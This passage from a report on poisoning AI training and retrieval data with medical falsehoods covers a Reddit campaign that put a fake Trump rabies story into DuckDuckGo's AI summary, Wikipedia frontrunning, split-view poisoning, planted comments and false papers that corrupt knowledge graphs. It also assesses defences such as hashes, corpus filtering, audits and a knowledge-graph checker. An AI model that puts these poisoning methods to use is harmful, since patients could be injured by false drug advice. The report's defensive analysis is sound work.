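One poisoning campaign in 2026 involved a health topic, though only as a joke. Members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI spread a story that President Trump had caught rabies. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, describes the fake posts, screenshots and imitation website behind it. The claim that Trump had died of the disease then appeared in the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group started that January and had 46,000 followers by August. A search summary draws on current pages, so the campaign affected live retrieval.

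As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed medical attack through pretraining data. The bixonimania test came closest, but researchers ran it, and its early results probably came from live retrieval rather than pretraining. The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that few people are trying. It is weaker evidence that no one has succeeded, because a planted article looks like a sincere one and most developers keep their corpora private.

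### From a false answer to an injured patient

A false answer injures someone only if several things happen in turn. If $n$ people ask the question, the expected number of injuries is

$$H = n \times p \times u \times h$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model gives the false answer, $u$ is the chance that a person who gets it acts on it without checking, and $h$ is the chance that doing so causes injury.

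Two examples of bad medical advice are recommending a useless and occasionally harmful home treatment for the common cold, and saying that St John's wort is safe to take with ciclosporin. Ciclosporin stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. St John's wort, a herbal remedy sold without a prescription, can lower the level of ciclosporin in the blood enough for rejection to begin. The invented numbers below illustrate how the two cases differ.

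| | Cold treatment | St John's wort with ciclosporin |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of the false answer | 2% | 30% |
| False answers given | 20,000 | 600 |
| People who act on one without checking | 10,000 | 300 |
| Chance of injury | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Injuries | 10 | 15 |

When asked about the herb, the chatbot is more likely to give the false answer because fewer web pages give the correct one. This false answer also causes more injuries, even though the chatbot gives it far less often overall.

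The error about colds would be much more likely to be noticed. Almost everyone has had a cold, and 20,000 strange answers would reach parents, nurses and journalists, some of whom would post them online. Very few of the people asking about ciclosporin could recognise the mistake. If a patient then began to reject the transplanted organ, the doctors would first consider several common explanations, and might never learn that the patient had taken the herb or consulted a chatbot.

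When a dangerous combination involves only prescribed drugs, a doctor and a pharmacist both have a chance to stop it, and pharmacy software usually warns about it. These checks don't help someone who buys the second product in a supermarket. They also help less if the doctor has asked the same model about the combination.

It is uncertain how many people check a chatbot's health advice. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment with 477 adults in which a chatbot gave false health advice. A chatty, humanlike style made people more confident in the advice. Checking the facts protected them, but only about half did so. Outside an experiment, when their own health is at stake, people might be more careful, or too worried to look further. Checking also works best for the cold treatment, where almost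 any health site will contradict the chatbot. For an obscure drug, a search might turn up the attacker's own pages.

In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the company's platform, that users have no way to report it, and that independent researchers can't measure it. So a hospital that saw one unexplained rejection couldn't find out that patients elsewhere had received the same answer.

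## What can prevent, detect or limit the damage

Site owners, archive operators, developers and hospitals each have a chance to stop a planted falsehood. Stopping it early takes less work because no model has been trained on it yet, but a site owner or a developer filtering a corpus doesn't know which claim an attacker is targeting. A hospital can check the model's answers directly, but it has to find a few false ones among many correct ones.

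### On the sites where attackers write

Graf and colleagues recommend that site owners make people log in before commenting, limit how fast anyone can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages on which they found comments, so changing its default settings would do more than persuading owners one at a time. If every WordPress site blocked anonymous comments, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in a corpus would have to try about 1.3 million pages instead of 190,000, assuming WordPress also runs 85.2% of the pages where strangers can comment.

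Requiring logins doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to register accounts, and it puts off some honest commenters. The site owner also bears the burden, while most of the benefit goes to AI developers and their users. The best hope for this defence is probably that owners already want to keep out spam. Logins have no effect on an attacker who publishes on his own site.

### When the copy is made

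Frontrunning depends on knowing when Wikipedia will copy an article, so Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order over a longer period. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit. If the copying takes 24 hours, a bad edit has roughly a 2.5 in 24 chance of being copied before it is undone. That would protect about 90% of articles.

The remaining 10% is more fairly compared with the rougher estimate that an attacker could poison about a third with no defence. It is higher than the earlier estimate of 6.5%, but that figure assumes the worst case for the attacker. Random order also helps less if the attacker keeps restoring the edit from new accounts.

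Wikipedia could do better by holding each copy for a day and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues calculate that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A day's delay would make little difference to a developer. But somebody has to notice the edit, so a wrong dose in a little-read article, or in a language edition with few moderators, could outlast any reasonable delay. Carlini and colleagues sent Wikimedia both proposals but don't report that it adopted either.

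Cryptographic hashes are a more exact remedy for split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image changes the code. If a dataset lists a hash beside each web address, the user's software can discard any file that no longer matches. When Carlini and colleagues began their work, only two of the ten datasets they studied included hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two did not check them. Six datasets added hashes after the warning: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, and four from the LAION family. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made 75% of the requests they had logged.

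Checking downloaded images against hashes of the original files discards a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would therefore reject 62% of the available images, most of them presumably altered for harmless reasons such as resizing. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image that passes the check.

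A hash also doesn't show whether a page was accurate when it was first crawled. If a false article about warfarin is online when Common Crawl downloads it, the article will pass every later hash check. For ordinary web pages, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if many sites agree on it. This rule would work well for warfarin and ibuprofen, which thousands of pages discuss. For a rare drug, it could discard a true warning that only two sites carry, or accept a false one from an attacker with twenty sites.

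### While building the corpus

Much of the vulnerability that Graf and colleagues measured comes from comments on web pages, and a developer could eliminate that part by having the extraction software remove them. Graf and colleagues suggest either doing this or applying a separate, stricter set of filters to comments. Only 3.4% of crawled pages have comments, so removing them would lose little text overall, but the lost text would include informal language in which patients describe symptoms. Removing comments would also leave in whole articles and forum posts, unless the software treated those as comments too.

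Graf and colleagues also suggest that developers could give less weight to pages where strangers can post, or compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat new user-written text as suspicious. Comparison needs an earlier copy, and about a third of the addresses in the November 2026 crawl had none. It would also flag every active discussion, because legitimate new comments appear between crawls. Graf and colleagues tested none of these ideas, so nobody has measured how much poison or good text they would remove.

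#### Reading it all, or trusting only some of it

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive. At 20,000 tokens an hour, a brisk reading pace, the 150 billion tokens of C4 would take roughly 7.5 million hours to read, or a year's work for 3,750 people.

A developer could instead train only on text that someone has already reviewed, as BioGPT's developers did with PubMed abstracts. This keeps out nearly all web poisoning, but the model learns little about how patients talk, and PubMed abstracts mention surprisingly few of the conditions that make a drug dangerous. The model's knowledge is also less current, because reviewed articles appear months after the work they describe.

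Many developers will prefer to keep the web text and repeat the reviewed text, as The Pile does. Suppose the only articles on a drug in a corpus are 20 reviewed ones and 50 planted ones, so that the planted articles make up 71% of the training text about it. If the developer repeats each reviewed article five times, the planted share falls to 33%. With only two reviewed articles, the same repetition lowers it only from 96% to 83%. Giving trusted sources extra weight therefore helps least with obscure drugs, where an attack is most likely to succeed.

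### Repairing or testing the finished model

Alber and colleagues tried to repair the models they had poisoned. Neither rewording the prompts (prompt engineering) nor training the models further to follow instructions reduced the effect of the poison, TechSpot reports. Retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies the model with relevant documents along with the question, didn't help either, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*.

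The failure of retrieval is the most discouraging of these results, because hospitals often rely on trusted documents to keep a model accurate. But neither account gives figures, and current chatbots are probably better at using documents than the team's experimental models were. Retrieval also has an advantage over retraining, since a hospital can correct a document in minutes.

Retrieval moves some of the risk into the document store. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on medical systems that retrieve more than one kind of material, such as scans and text. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking where retrieved material came from and isolating it from the rest of the system, so that instructions hidden in a document can't take control.

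Someone must find a false claim before corrective training can address it. In tests by Tian and Rizoiu, this training restored the facts more reliably than the decisions based on them.

Directly changing a model's internal workings looks no better so far. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested this on a model that had to spot dangerous cases among patients' messages and records. The best adjustment to the model's internal concept of a hazard made it catch 17 of the 85 hazards it had missed, but also made it miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Adjusting randomly chosen concepts worked about as well. The model wasn't poisoned, so the test concerns medical errors in general.

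Defences against poisoned fine-tuning work somewhat better. *SCOUT* (2025) tested five of them on seven small medical chatbots. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on average. The four existing methods reduced this to between 49% and 63%, and SCOUT's own method reduced it to 30%. These results don't carry over well to selective poisoning. One of the methods, ONION, deletes words that look out of place in a prompt, but an ordinary question about warfarin has no such words.

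#### Auditing written answers

Exams miss the attack because they ask too little about any one subject. An audit can ask about each subject many times and have people read the replies. If a model gives the false answer to a question with probability $p$, the number of replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a falsehood that appears in one reply in twenty, this comes to 59 replies, which an auditor who knows what to ask can easily read in an afternoon. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to check many more facts. The drug study by Rayeed and colleagues covered 574 drugs with six facts each, and asking about every fact 59 times would produce about 203,000 replies, not counting questions about doses or interactions.

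The reader must also look for the meaning of a false claim rather than its exact form. As Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on the false bushfire posts, replies that gave the planted figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. But decisions that depended on the reported number got slightly worse, from 78 wrong out of 96 to 86, because the models went on giving figures that were far too high. (Models trained on neutral text also did badly, with 68 wrong, so the false posts caused only part of this.)

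People can judge replies reliably when the facts are simple. Two annotators who labelled 660 replies about capital cities agreed on 656. Medical replies are harder to judge and need more expensive annotators, which is the main reason to have a program do the first pass.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues designed such a program. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (warfarin, prevents, blood clots). Suppose a poisoned model writes "Mesna relieves joint pain." The check then goes roughly like this:

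1. The program picks out the medical terms and the relation between them, which gives (mesna, treats, joint pain).
2. It matches the terms to the graph's own vocabulary, where joint pain may appear as "arthralgia".
3. It looks for the triple in the graph. The graph connects mesna with bladder damage from chemotherapy, but has no link from mesna to joint pain.
4. Since it finds no support for the claim, it flags the sentence.

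The program can be used without access to the training data and without any particular reason to suspect mesna. According to NYU Langone, it works with any model, in nearly real time, on consumer hardware. It is also the only defence that has done well against models whose medical pretraining data was poisoned, catching 91.9% of the harmful content they produced.

A claim can be true even when the graph has no triple to support it. The program will flag a correct statement about a drug approved last month if nobody has added the drug to the graph yet. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* notes that maintaining these graphs is costly and that they may lag behind clinical knowledge. Longer correct answers are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If 3% of a model's true statements are missing from the graph, and the program flags any answer with at least one unsupported statement,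 it will wrongly flag about 26% of correct answers that contain ten statements.

Some false statements will also pass. "Warfarin is the usual treatment for blood clots in early pregnancy" is dangerous advice because warfarin can cause birth defects. But the triple extracted from it may leave out the pregnancy and become (warfarin, treats, blood clots), which is true. Wrong doses could also pass if the graph records only that a drug treats a disease, and not how much to take. An attacker who knew about the checker could choose claims of this kind.

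#### How often an alarm would be right

The 91.9% is the checker's sensitivity, $R$, the share of harmful content that it flags. Its precision, $P$, is the share of flagged content that really is harmful. Alber and colleagues also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.857\times 0.919}{2\times 0.919-0.857}\approx 0.80$$

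About one alarm in five was false. That rate would be tolerable in a hospital, but it applies only if harmful answers are as common there as they were in the test.

If half of the test material was harmful, a precision of 80% means the checker wrongly flagged about 22.6% of the harmless half. The table applies the same two rates to 10,000 answers from models that give harmful answers less often.

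| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,595 | 1,128 | 80% |
| 10% | 919 | 2,031 | 31% |
| 1% | 92 | 2,234 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 2,255 | 0.4% |

If 1% of answers were harmful, a clinician who investigated every alarm would find 24 harmless answers for each harmful one. This figure assumes that half of the test material was harmful. If only a fifth was, the false-alarm rate would be 5.6%, and precision at 1% prevalence would rise to about 14%. Six in seven alarms would still be false, and people soon stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

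Medical test sets often contain a much higher share of hazardous cases than real practice does. *Interpretability without actionability* used 200 cases written by physicians, 132 of which involved a hazard, and 200 real cases from Medicaid patients, 12 of which did. A checker tuned on the first set would look much worse on the second.

False alarms matter less if a developer uses the checker for audits and compares two models. The same gaps in the graph will cause false alarms for both, so if one model triggers many more alarms about a drug, that would point to a real difference between them. A reviewer could then read only the replies about that drug. The comparison wouldn't reveal a falsehood that both models had learned from the same web pages.

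According to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, Alber regards the checker as a temporary patch and would rather see medical chatbots go through well-designed randomised trials. Trials would give much better evidence than exam scores that a chatbot helps patients. But a trial with 5,000 patients might include nobody who takes the drug an attacker chose, so it could miss selective poisoning for the same reason an exam does.

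#### Poisoning the graph itself

Software builds many knowledge graphs by extracting relations from medical papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a false paper can corrupt such a graph. The study's graph drew on 3,818,528 papers and covered 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases. Other software then ranked the drugs by apparent relevance to each disease, as a researcher looking for new treatments might.

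Adding a single false link between a drug and a disease raised the share of tested drugs that ranked in the top ten for the disease from 1.9% to 64.3%. In a second test, mixing one false abstract written by a language model in with millions of real ones moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

Yang, Xu and colleagues measured rankings, while the checker looks for one particular triple, so their result doesn't apply directly to the checker. To fool the checker, an attacker only needs to get the false triple extracted, and even a crude method often achieved this. When the researchers took real abstracts and swapped in the names of an unrelated drug and disease, the software recorded a false link for at least 30% of the pairs. An attacker could therefore use the same false study both to teach the model a claim and to make the checker accept it.

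Graphs built from peer-reviewed papers resisted the attack better than graphs built from preprints, and large, varied graphs resisted it better than small ones. A strict filter for suspicious links also reduced the attack's effect, but it discarded more genuine links. GPT-4 was poor at spotting the false papers, and 78.2% of them got past even its strict setting. Rare and new drugs were the most exposed, as they probably are in a training corpus.

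A graph whose editors approve every entry would be much harder to poison. It would also be smaller and slower to update, so the checker would wrongly flag more correct statements. TechSpot describes the New York team's graph as validated, which should count in its favour, but Alber and colleagues' result does not show how the checker would perform after an attack on the graph.

### What officials advise and what the law requires

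Most official guidance on poisoned data is voluntary. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers both split-view poisoning and frontrunning, and advises organisations to record where their data came from, verify it with hashes, and use digital signatures to confirm who changed it. It also suggests that anyone who adopts another company's model should ask for assurances about the training data. A hospital could ask for these now, although it can't force a developer to answer.

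The US standards agency NIST updated its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. The taxonomy defines types of poisoning and reviews known countermeasures and their limits. It is useful for writing a contract or a test plan, but it is not binding.

Medical device law imposes some security requirements. In the United States, the maker of a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, along with a list of the device's software components. The law doesn't mention training data. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI lists data poisoning as a threat, but it is only a draft, and even final FDA guidance contains recommendations rather than requirements.

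The European Union's AI Act specifically requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of their training data. The Act's original timetable applied the requirement to medical devices from August 2027. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so a maker could presumably comply with some combination of the defences above.

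Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker claims for it. If a company doesn't promote its general chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, the chatbot will usually fall outside medical device rules, even when millions of people ask it about their medicines. The AI Act requires developers of general models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary may reveal which large sites a model learned from, but it won't show whether 250 of the pages were false.
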